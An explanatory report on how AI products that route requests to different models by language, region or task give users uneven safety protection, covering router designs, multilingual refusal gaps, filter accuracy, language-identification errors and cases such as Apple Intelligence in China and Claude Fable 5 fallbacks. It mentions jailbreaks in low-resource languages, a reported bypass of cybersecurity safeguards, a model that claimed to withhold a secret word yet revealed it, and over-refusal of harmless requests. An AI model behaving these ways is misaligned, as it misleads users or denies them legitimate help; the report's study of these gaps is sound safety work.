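# Uneven safety when AI systems send different languages, regions or tasks to different models

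## What is model routing, and what is a safety guarantee?

Model routing means running one AI product on several language models, with a router that selects which model answers each request. The router may be a fixed rule or a trained classifier. Users usually see one product with one name, but the model behind it can change with their language, country or task.

Suppose a woman in Mombasa asks an assistant, in English, which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The router sends her question to a large general-purpose model. Her neighbour asks the same question in Swahili, and the router sends it to a smaller model that its developer tuned for African languages. Both may get good advice, but the quality may differ because one model may be better at chemistry or write clearer Swahili. One model may refuse because the question resembles a request for a recipe for a dangerous mixture, while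 the other answers. The filter that screens for dangerous requests may work well in English and badly in Swahili. The two models may also run in different countries, with different rules on how long the provider may keep the conversation. A route consists of the model that answers, the filters around it and the place where the data are processed.

No published study appears to have measured the end-to-end safety of a live product that routes by language. Researchers have separately measured how routers choose models, how models behave in different languages, and what filters catch. Any conclusion about a whole product is an inference from those separate measurements.

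### Routers and the reasons for using them

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, treat the router as a function that takes a query and returns the number of one model out of N distinct models. The best router is the one that maximises

λQ(R) − C(R)

where Q(R) is the quality of the answers that router R produces, C(R) is what they cost, and λ sets how much the operator will pay for quality. *RouteJudge* (2026), a paper on a platform for comparing routers, adds delay and the needs of the particular task to the list of aims. Safety has no term of its own in the formula. It counts only so far as whoever measures quality marks a harmful answer down.

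Companies route requests between models partly to save money, the motive with the clearest figures. In *LLMRank* (2025), a router set to balance cost against quality scored 1.8% below GPT-4-1106, an OpenAI model from late 2023, at nearly a twelfth of the cost. That ratio is out of date, but it gives an idea of how much an operator could save. Smaller models also tend to answer faster. A company may prefer a model that writes a particular language well, or may need one that local law permits, as with Apple's use of Alibaba's Qwen in China. Some routing is also meant to reduce risk. When a check flags a request, the system may hand it to another, usually less capable, model in a handover called a fallback.

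"Routing" also has an unrelated meaning inside a single model. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several sub-networks, called "experts", and a small internal switch sends each fragment of text through a few of them. The developer trains, tests and releases the experts together as one model. A router between whole models chooses among finished systems, which may come from different companies with different views on what a model should refuse.

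### How a model comes to refuse, and what a filter adds

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. This stage doesn't reliably teach it to refuse requests, which it learns mostly from later training. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) name the usual techniques in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human labour by having a model criticise and revise answers against a written list of principles. Safety fine-tuning trains the model directly on examples of requests and suitable responses. In red teaming, testers attack the model to find requests that still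 get harmful answers, and developers can then train it to respond safely to them.

This training depends on examples, and most of them are in English. The model has to apply what it learned from them to languages in which it has seen few refusals and perhaps little text of any kind. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to uneven language coverage in the original training text, a shortage of preference data from native speakers, and internal representations of danger that carry over poorly between languages. Developers have not always tried to address this problem. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 top-ranked models that came with a system report. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red teaming in more than one language.

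A filter, which vendors often call a guardrail, is a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs. Because it sits outside the model, a company can replace it or switch it off without retraining anything, and the same model can have strict filters in one product and none in another. A filter can also act as a router, as in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. According to the article *Behold Mythos!*, classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The system then either refuses the request or passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user of the switch.

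### Measuring harmful answers and needless refusals

Counting refusals is a poor way to measure safety, since a model can refuse and comply in the same answer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models in ten languages by government AI institutes from several countries. In some Swahili cases, a model said it would not reveal a secret word but revealed it anyway.

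Conversely, a model can look cautious in the statistics only because it answers badly. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests in English and ten African languages, including Swahili. Models often failed to help with unsafe requests only because their answers were garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. The paper calls this "incidental non-assistance", and it could disappear as soon as the model's command of the language improves.

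The more useful measure is the unsafe response rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. If testers send 200 harmful requests and 12 get harmful answers, the rate is 6%. Much of the literature calls this the "attack success rate", which *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) defines in the same way.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, such as the question about cleaners. Unlike the unsafe response rate, the over-refusal rate is calculated over harmless requests, so a model that refuses 9 out of 300 has a rate of 3%. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refuses everything has an unsafe response rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%. In tests across 12 South Asian languages, *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found that some models refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts,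 while others let unsafe output through.

"Low-resource" describes how much training text is available in a language, regardless of how many people speak it. Bengali has well over 200 million speakers, and researchers still disagree about how to classify it. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) uses the classes defined by Joshi and colleagues, which are based on both raw text and labelled data (text that people have annotated for a task). *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) classifies several of the same languages differently. The shares and speaker numbers below follow the Joshi scheme.

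| Class | Share of the world's languages | Speakers | Tested in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* | Tested in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | about 94% | 1.2 billion | Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
| Mid-resource | about 4.5% | 1.8 billion | Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew | Arabic, Korean, Thai |
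| High-resource | about 1.5% | 4.7 billion | Mandarin, Arabic, Italian, Hindi, English | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese |

Bengali and Arabic are each classed differently in the two papers, so averages for "low-resource languages" from different studies may cover quite different languages.

### What a safety guarantee has to contain

A useful safety guarantee is a claim that identifies the harms, users, languages and system version it covers, and includes the failure rate measured in testing, with its uncertainty. Without these details, nobody can check the statement "the model is safe". Even with them, the claim is weaker than a guarantee in the everyday sense, because measuring how often a system failed a test cannot establish that it will never fail.

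Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 comes close to supplying all four. The company tested the final version of the model on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It reported the share of responses that did not facilitate the requested harm in two settings. The share was 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points, through the programming interface with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation). It was 99.53%, plus or minus 0.08 points, on the consumer site claude.ai with a near-final version of its system prompt.

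The unsafe response rates were therefore 5.33% through the interface and 0.47% on the site. The same model was about eleven times as likely to fail the test through the interface, which is why a guarantee has to name the system and not just the model. Over-refusal was only slightly higher on the site, at 0.34% compared with 0% through the interface. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. The tests also left out the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in production, so neither unsafe response rate is the failure rate of the full product.

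For the neighbour in Mombasa, the larger problem is that the language list omits Swahili, and the headline figures pool the seven languages it includes. Yong and colleagues use older results, for models from 2022 and 2023, to show how much pooling can hide. Vicuna, an open chatbot, had an average harmlessness score of 69.3 across ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2, 85.6 to 82.2, but its lowest score in any language was 62.6, compared with 70.1 for PaLM-2. Someone choosing a model for speakers of many languages could reasonably prefer PaLM-2 for its higher minimum, despite its lower average.

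The uncertainty matters most when tests are small, as they often are outside English. Twelve failures in 200 requests give a measured rate of 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5% to 10%. Even zero failures in 200 requests are consistent with a true rate of about 1.5%. These ranges account only for chance in which requests were chosen. Graders also make mistakes, and not equally in every language. When Vij and colleagues compared an AI judge with human annotators, they disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones.

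### Three sources of unevenness

Two users of a routed product can get different protection because of a within-model gap, a between-model gap, or uneven filters.

A within-model gap is a difference in one model's safety behaviour between two languages, and it exists without any routing. Azime and colleagues had an AI judge score how well models handled safety and risk, from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 76.0 in English and averaged 32.2 in the African languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 and 96.7. These are quality scores, so they cannot be converted into rates of unsafe responses. The judge was from the same GPT-5.6 family as Luna, the top scorer, which could have inflated Luna's scores but would not explain why Llama's score fell by more than half between English and the African languages.

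A between-model gap is a difference between two models given the same requests in the same language. A router adds this gap when it sends Swahili speakers to one model and English speakers to another. In the government institutes' test, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili, depending on the type of harm. Across the whole test, the better model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. That 11-point difference is about as large as the gap between English and the weaker languages within each model, which Vij and colleagues put at roughly 10 to 15%. These figures are rough because they come from a single run per language on models that are now old.

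A router can create such a gap even when it works as its operator intended. In the AfriGuard tests, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted to African languages, scored 46.3 points for its writing in those languages, close to the 46.8 scored by Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has more than three times as many parameters. On safety and risk, the smaller model scored 55.1 and the larger one 68.5. An operator who compared only language quality and running cost would probably pick the smaller model, and Swahili speakers would unintentionally be given a less safe one.

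Filters are also uneven, since a classifier trained mainly on English can misjudge a request in another language regardless of which model receives it. Azime and colleagues had filters classify requests in African languages as safe or unsafe. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Nearly half of the filters scored 53.1% or less. Guessing would score about 50%, because about half of the requests were harmful. Llama Guard and WildGuard, two widely used filters, mostly erred by missing harmful requests. Others tended to flag safe requests, which affects users in much the same way as over-refusal.

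These gaps can favor different groups of users. According to the AfriGuard scores, a product that moved its Swahili requests from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.6 Luna would protect Swahili speakers far better than before. If its English requests stayed with Llama, English speakers would have the weaker model.

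## Which products already give different users different models?

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's devices, uses different models in mainland China than elsewhere. Claude Fable 5 sends some requests to an older model based on their topic. The companies have documented both arrangements, at least in part. Products that openly choose a model by the user's language are much harder to find. Language tends to affect which model a user gets indirectly, through the country where they bought their phone, the version of a product they use, or the supplier behind a local service.

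### Region: Apple Intelligence in China

Apple Intelligence summarises emails, rewrites text, edits photos and extends the voice assistant Siri. In many countries Siri can pass a question to OpenAI's ChatGPT. China restricts foreign AI, and companies there must register every generative model they offer to the public, as The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China* explained. Apple therefore needed Chinese partners as well as official permission.

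In July 2026 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, licensed Apple Intelligence, about 22 months after the features first appeared elsewhere. It licensed six other smartphone AI services at the same time, including Samsung's and Huawei's, according to a South China Morning Post report excerpted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026). Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, told it that Apple Intelligence in China would include Alibaba's Qwen model. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) reports that Alibaba also confirmed this to Reuters. Baidu said it was working with Apple too.

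Apple needed further clearance for a consumer launch. By mid-October the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had issued permits to add Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's image generator, to iPhones, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

Apple has reportedly trained a language model for China with Alibaba's help, but this is the least certain part of the arrangement. Reuters reported it from its sources, and MacRumors' *Apple Trained Own AI Model for China Market With Help From Alibaba* repeated the report. In early November, Hüber wrote in *Qwen-Chatbot*, an article for the German site ComputerBase, that nothing more was known about the model or its role in the new features.

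On 31 October, Apple confirmed that it uses Qwen in Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, the feature that answers questions about what the camera sees (凤凰网, *苹果智能将登陆中国*, 2026). Siri can send Qwen certain requests, including questions about photos and documents. In Writing Tools, Apple's own software proofreads, rewrites and summarises, while Qwen writes new text. Users must first sign in with a Qwen account or through Apple, which may affect how their data is handled.

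The developer beta followed on 4 November, as TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) reported. In that version, Visual Intelligence has separate buttons for asking, translating and searching. Qwen answers the questions, and Baidu supplies the image search by default, according to DoNews' *一文看清楚：iPhone 国行 AI主要有哪些功能*. The task therefore determines which of the suppliers available in the user's region responds, even within one screen.

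Apple has not yet released the features publicly. It extended the beta to iPads and Macs in mid-November, and on 2 December MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) still listed iOS 27.3 as due that month. Ordinary users in China have had the features only briefly, when Apple accidentally switched them on for some people in March, months before the licence.

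The Chinese version apparently depends on where the device was bought. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* described a 2025 plan under which only devices bought in China would have to use local models, and those bought abroad would keep the standard version. iPhones bought in China would therefore run Qwen whatever language their owners spoke. Apple Intelligence already worked in Chinese by then, so a Mandarin speaker with an iPhone from Singapore could use the standard version. Apple may have changed the details since.

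The filters would also differ, because Alibaba was to screen the output to meet the Chinese government's requirements. Such a filter might remove political content but miss instructions for making a dangerous chemical mixture, so stricter censorship isn't evidence of better protection from other harms. How the Chinese and standard versions compare on harmful requests is unknown.

### Other regional differences

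Apple's newest assistant, Siri AI, is missing from the Chinese beta and from iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple introduced it in June 2026, and it runs on the company's next generation of models. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to open themselves to competitors, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met essential privacy and security standards, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

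The two sides disagree about the cause, but the effect is that the version of Siri a person gets could depend on the device. Apple planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs and on its Vision Pro headset, so someone in Dublin could have the new assistant on a laptop and the old one on a phone, with the same language and country on both. Any safety test of "Siri in Ireland" would have to specify the device.

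Carmakers also use different AI suppliers in different markets. Mercedes-Benz has added Doubao, an AI assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, to an updated E-Class with a cockpit developed in China, according to a headline at TechNode. What the assistant refuses to do depends partly on the company that trained the model, though a driver might reasonably think of the assistant as a Mercedes product.

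A regional rule also requires a way to tell which users it covers. A phone maker knows where it sold a phone, but an online service may know much less about its users. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version which has fewer safeguards and is for vetted organisations. The controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

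### Task: the fallbacks in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic built the fallback because Fable 5 could help an attacker more than an Opus model could. Sending a flagged request to Opus removes that extra help but still gives most people an answer.

The swap appears to work as intended for cybersecurity. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers kept passing the tasks to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, scored far higher on tests of skills such as exploit development. These results come from the company that built the system, and they measure capability rather than whether the classifiers detect dangerous requests equally well in every language.

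Anthropic has since put similar classifiers on its newer Opus models. The model a user is switched to now depends on both the topic and the model they started with. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Starting model | Flagged cybersecurity request | Flagged biology request | Flagged request about building advanced AI | Flagged attempt to copy the model's abilities |
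|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Fable 5.2, the newest version, also sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate depended on what people asked about. The first classifiers caught almost all biology questions and most chemistry questions. A biology student would have seen fallbacks constantly, whereas someone who used Fable 5 to edit novels might never have seen one. The question from Mombasa about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix could easily have gone to Opus 4.8. The launch announcement didn't break the 5% down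 by language, so readers can't tell from it whether Swahili speakers met fallbacks more or less often than English speakers.

Anthropic later narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting the rules for what it should flag and retraining it on new data produced from those rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 can now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. It still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons.

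By contrast, Anthropic had tightened its cybersecurity safeguards a few weeks earlier, after researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Within one summer, programmers became more likely to be sent to an older model and patients asking about their blood tests became less likely, although neither group had changed what it asked.

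Text that the user never wrote can also trigger a fallback. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, connected apps and its memory of earlier conversations. A request to summarize a long report could trigger a fallback because the report contains a passage on toxicology. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, so one flagged passage can determine which model answers many harmless questions afterward. Switching back may not help, because the passage is still in the conversation and the classifiers may flag it again.

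How a request is handled also depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, automatic switching to Opus is on by default, and if a user turns it off, a flagged conversation pauses instead. Developers who use the API must set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. Of two apps that advertise Fable 5, one could therefore answer a flagged question with Opus while the other returns nothing. Updates can also arrive at different times. The August biology classifier reached Anthropic's own services first, and customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait.

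The route can also depend on who is asking. Security teams and life science organisations can apply for versions with looser safeguards. Anthropic also says it is using "account trust signals" to refine the safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5, but it doesn't list them. If those signals vary by country or payment method, they could produce unintended regional differences, though there is no public evidence on whether they do.

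### Task: OpenAI's GPT-5 router

OpenAI had already tried a broader kind of task routing when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT began to choose automatically between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The router chose based on the type of conversation, how hard the question was, whether the answer needed tools such as web search, and whether the user had asked the model to think hard. OpenAI trained it partly on records of when users switched models by hand. The router failed for part of the first day and sent many questions to the wrong model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5 had seemed much less capable as a result.

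In September 2025 OpenAI added a safety rule that moved ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model when the system detected signs of acute distress, even if the user had selected another model. OpenAI expected the reasoning model to follow its safety guidelines more consistently. In October the company updated its fast model to respond better to people in distress and began sending sensitive messages to that model.

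These handovers differ from Anthropic's because they respond to a different danger. A person in distress needs the model that will respond with the most care, which may be the most capable one, whereas a person who may be planning a cyberattack gets a less capable model.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed the automatic switch to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. They then got the fast model unless they chose reasoning themselves, while customers on more expensive plans kept the router. OpenAI has released several newer models since then, so the router and the rule for sensitive conversations may work differently in ChatGPT today.

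### Language: a rule that companies seldom declare

Among large products, Apple's Siri AI comes closest to having a declared rule that gives users different models based on their language. Apple made the assistant available in more languages on 26 October 2026. Until then, speakers of those languages presumably had to use another language or stay with the older Siri. This was a launch schedule, so the difference ends for each language when Apple adds it, whereas a permanent rule would keep sending, for example, Swahili to one model and English to another.

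Models for particular languages more often reach people through separate services. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit that works in Kenya, adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Swahili in 2023 for its text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. In Indonesia, the telecoms company Indosat and the technology company GoTo launched Sahabat-AI in 2024, a family of models for Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese. A Kenyan mother who uses Jacaranda's service gets the model its developers picked, which has the same effect on her as if a general assistant had routed her question to that model.

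Some services use translation to support several languages. Kisan e-Mitra, the Indian government's chatbot for a farm income-support scheme, works in regional languages with the help of Bhashini, the government's translation and speech service. If a service translates each question before passing it to the model, questions in different languages are processed differently even if one model writes every answer. The answer a farmer gets in Tamil then depends on the translation as well as the model, and a mistranslated word could cause the model to refuse a harmless question about pesticide.

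A company could also route by language without announcing it. Users would have trouble noticing, since they rarely compare answers to the same question in two languages. Public documents can therefore show that declared language rules are rare, but not how many undeclared ones exist.

Choosing a model by region can look like choosing it by language, because most people with the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence will speak Mandarin and most people with the standard version won't. A tester who compared Mandarin answers in Beijing with English answers in Boston couldn't tell whether a difference came from the language or the model. To separate the two effects, the tester would need to ask the same questions in both languages on an iPhone bought in China and on one bought elsewhere.

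## How does a router choose, and where do harmful requests end up?

The simplest router is a fixed rule that uses one fact about a request, such as the country of the user's account, the device or the detected language, to look up a model in a table. The subject of the request has no effect, so questions about baking bread and making a bomb go to the same model if the same user asks them in the same language. More complex routers analyse the request itself. A trained router estimates which model would give the better answer, while a policy router runs several classifiers and then picks from the models that the operator's rules permit.

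### Fixed rules

An operator who routes by language can choose a model for each language by testing every candidate in it. *Language-Routed RAG and Direct Option Scoring for Multilingual Financial QA* (2026) describes such a system for multiple-choice questions about finance. It sends Greek questions to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, English ones to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, and Arabic, Chinese and Hindi ones to the newer Qwen3 14B. Llama answered 90.7% of the Greek questions correctly, compared with 71.2% for Qwen3. In English, Qwen3 scored 57.1%, compared with 80.0% for Qwen2.5, although that test had just 35 questions.

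Each of these choices makes sense for accuracy. But Greek speakers get the smallest of the three models, from a different company, and its exam score doesn't measure which harmful requests it refuses.

Unlike a rule based on country or device, a rule based on language requires language detection, and every detection error can send someone to the wrong model.

### Errors in language identification

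Many language identification tools use a method called fastText. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (Radoła, Crego and Yvon, 2026) explains that fastText gives each word and each short run of letters a learned list of numbers, averages the lists over the whole text, and converts the average into a probability for each language. A short or informal message may contain very few clues to its language, unlike a long sentence.

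High published scores often come from clean text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language identification tools on web text in 109 languages, labelled by speakers of those languages. GlotLID, one of the tools with the widest coverage, had an F1 score of 96.5 on professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. OpenAI's GPT-5, a large language model from 2025, scored slightly below GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages (91.8 to 93.5) and far below it on African languages (66.6 to 90.6).

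Chat messages probably resemble social media posts more than web pages. Language identification tools struggle with social media posts too. In *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025), a tool called ConLID scored 94.1 on clean translated text but 59.2 on tweets. The eight tools tested often scored below 30 on low-resource languages.

Language identification is also less reliable on short messages. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for a whole sentence but only 0.31 for a single word. It labelled the English phrase "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. Adding single words to the training data of a similar tool raised the one-word figure to 0.50. A router that checks each message separately could therefore switch models mid-conversation because of a two-word follow-up. Checking the whole conversation would give it more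 text to use.

Dialects and related languages raise a different problem, because even people disagree about how to label them. In the CommonLID data, 2,043 lines had two conflicting labels, and in 1,218 of them both labels were kinds of Arabic. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also used a simple tool to remove stray English from the data, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona and three other languages because the tool mistook too much of them for English. A language rule that relied on such a tool would send many Pidgin speakers to the English model. That might help them if the English model is safer, but the operator wouldn't have planned it.

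Many people also mix languages within a sentence. When Ojo and colleagues tested language-identification tools on such sentences, most tools almost never named both languages. The best result was naming both in 16% of sentences, for Basque mixed with Spanish. The tools found one of the two languages about half the time, and they favoured dominant languages such as English. If someone in Mombasa mixes Swahili and English, a router could send one message to one model and the next to another, depending on which language supplied more of the words.

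Writing a language in an unusual script removes one of the strongest clues to which language it is. Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart in their own scripts, but many people type both in Latin letters, where the two languages share words and spellings. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier tools identified Indian languages with nearly 99% accuracy in their own scripts and about 80% in Latin letters. Training on text with more natural variation in spelling raised the F1 score on the Latin-letter test from 74.7 to 88.2. Script can also point to the wrong language. According to *NusaAksara* (2025), models often mistook Malay and Javanese for Arabic when the text used Jawi or Pegon, which resemble Arabic script.

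These studies tested identification tools by themselves. *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) tested a working router, which detects script and language and then chooses between an English model and a multilingual one. The models assigned customer messages to the billing department, the technical department or neither. The router correctly sent 313 of 322 messages in 12 languages other than English to the multilingual model. All nine errors were among the 28 Turkish messages, so the router failed on nearly a third of them despite an overall success rate of 97%. A rough check suggested that two of the messages labeled as Turkish were actually in English, which may explain some of the errors.

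The same study shows that even perfect detection wouldn't always be enough to choose the right model. On 156 messages that mixed English with Hindi, Spanish or Arabic, all in Latin letters, the English model was right 85% of the time and the multilingual one 79%. That difference could be due to chance, so nobody could say in advance which model was right for these users. A language model wrote all the messages, so real ones would probably be messier, and the task was unrelated to safety.

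### Trained routers

A trained router replaces the table with a prediction. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, built several that choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. For each request q, the router estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. It then compares the estimate with a threshold α between 0 and 1, which the operator sets:

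- if P(strong wins | q) ≥ α, the strong model answers;
- if P(strong wins | q) < α, the weak model answers.

Raising α saves money, because more requests go to the weak model.

One of these routers uses matrix factorisation, a technique from recommendation systems. A film service can represent each viewer and each film as a list of numbers, or vector, and combine the two to predict whether the viewer will like the film. The router does the same with models and requests:

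P(strong wins | q) = σ(δ(Mₛ, q) − δ(M_w, q))

δ(M, q) = w₂ᵀ(v_M ⊙ (W₁ᵀv_q + b))

Here Mₛ is the strong model, M_w is the weak one, and δ(M, q) is a score for how well model M would answer the request. The router calculates the probability in four steps:

1. A separate embedding model turns the request into a vector v_q. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The matrix W₁ and the vector b convert v_q to the same length as v_M, the vector that the router has learned for model M.
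3. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors position by position. The weights w₂ then add up the results to give the score δ.
4. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference between the two models' scores into a probability.

Suppose the strong model scores 1.2 on a request and the weak one scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 would therefore move the request from the strong model to the weak one.

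For any fixed pair of models, the formula reduces to σ applied to a weighted sum of the numbers in v_q plus a constant. The router therefore splits requests with a single flat boundary. Embeddings tend to place texts on the same topic close together, so a simple arithmetic question can easily land on the same side as a hard theorem. The router could likewise group requests by language if the embedding model places Swahili requests in a different area from English ones.

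Ong and colleagues also trained routers that read the request's text directly. One uses BERT, a small language model that suits classification. Another, known in the literature as the "causal LLM" router, uses Meta's Llama 3 8B.

All of them learned from people's preferences. The main data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. After cleaning, the data contained about 65,000 comparisons between 64 models. Any two models had very rarely been compared with each other, so Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers, treated the top two as strong and the third as weak, and kept only the request and the winner. They also generated about 120,000 more examples for around $700, using GPT-4 as the judge. The system therefore counts an answer as better if the voters or GPT-4 preferred it.

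The Arena conversations covered more than 100 languages, but 81% were in English, 3.1% in Chinese and 2.2% in Russian. All the other languages shared the remaining 14% or so. The router therefore had far fewer examples than in English to learn when a weak model's Swahili or Bengali is good enough.

A router can also rank requests correctly in a new language and still send too many of them to the weak model. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, studied this with 3,000 maths problems in ten languages, including Swahili. They trained small predictors to estimate from a model's internal activity, before it answered, whether it would get the problem right. Predictors trained only on English remained useful for ranking problems in the other nine languages, but they were less well calibrated, meaning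 their predicted chances of success were further from the actual success rates.

Poor calibration matters because the router applies the same threshold to every language. If it predicts that a weak model will succeed 80% of the time, and the model does so in English but succeeds only 60% of the time in Swahili, Swahili speakers get worse answers. Training on all ten languages, without increasing the total number of examples, cut the calibration error by 38–69%, depending on the model. The tests used maths problems with definite answers, and nobody knows whether the result carries over to requests that a model should refuse.

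Commercial routers work on similar principles. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, offers one in Bedrock, its service for running models from Amazon and other companies. A customer picks two models from the same family and makes one the default. The router predicts the quality of each model's answer and uses the other model only if its predicted quality is higher by a margin the customer sets. AWS cautions in *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* that the feature is "only optimized for English prompts".

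Microsoft trained the router in its Foundry service on hundreds of thousands of examples and lets customers favour quality, cost or a balance of the two. Its documentation lists the kinds of task in the training data, such as coding, summarising and mathematics, but does not break the data down by language. Every response includes the name of the model that produced it, so a developer could record which users get which model.

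### Policy routers

A policy router narrows the choice before it compares the models. Red Hat's *Intelligent inference request routing for large language models* (2025) sets out how this works in the vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source project:

1. A classifier sorts the request by subject.
2. Another classifier looks for personal data, and the router rules out any model that the operator hasn't approved for the kinds it finds.
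3. The router picks the remaining model with the best score for that subject.
4. If the subject classifier isn't confident enough, the request goes to a default model.

In Red Hat's example, a calculus question goes to Phi-4, the model with the top maths score. "Hello, how are you today?" doesn't fit any subject well, so it goes to the default model.

*vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, expanded version of the project. It can check thirteen properties of a request, including its language, the user's permissions and signs of a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safeguards). The simple checks take less than a millisecond, and those that need a neural network take 10 to 120 milliseconds. The operator combines the checks into rules using AND, OR and NOT, and each rule has its own list of permitted models and its own safety settings. A selection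 method, which may itself be a trained router, then chooses a model from the list.

This design can choose a model based on the danger a request poses. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026), from the same project, describes a two-stage check in which a fast classifier labels every request safe or unsafe, and a second classifier sorts the unsafe ones into nine kinds of hazard. The operator can then block requests that would violate someone's privacy, send those likely to produce misinformation to a model that is stronger on facts, and log requests for specialised advice.

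All of this depends on the classifiers, whose accuracy can vary with language or even script. *Script Gap* (2025) compared how well language models sorted the same health messages written in Indian scripts and in Latin letters. Across five models, the score was on average 5.4 points lower for the Latin versions. A safety classifier with a similar weakness would misclassify more harmful requests as ordinary when users typed Hindi in Latin letters.

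If a subject classifier is often unsure about Swahili, the router could send most Swahili requests to the default model, whatever they are about. The operator would have created a language rule by accident. If the operator had chosen a cheap default model to handle small talk, Swahili speakers would get that model for most of their requests.

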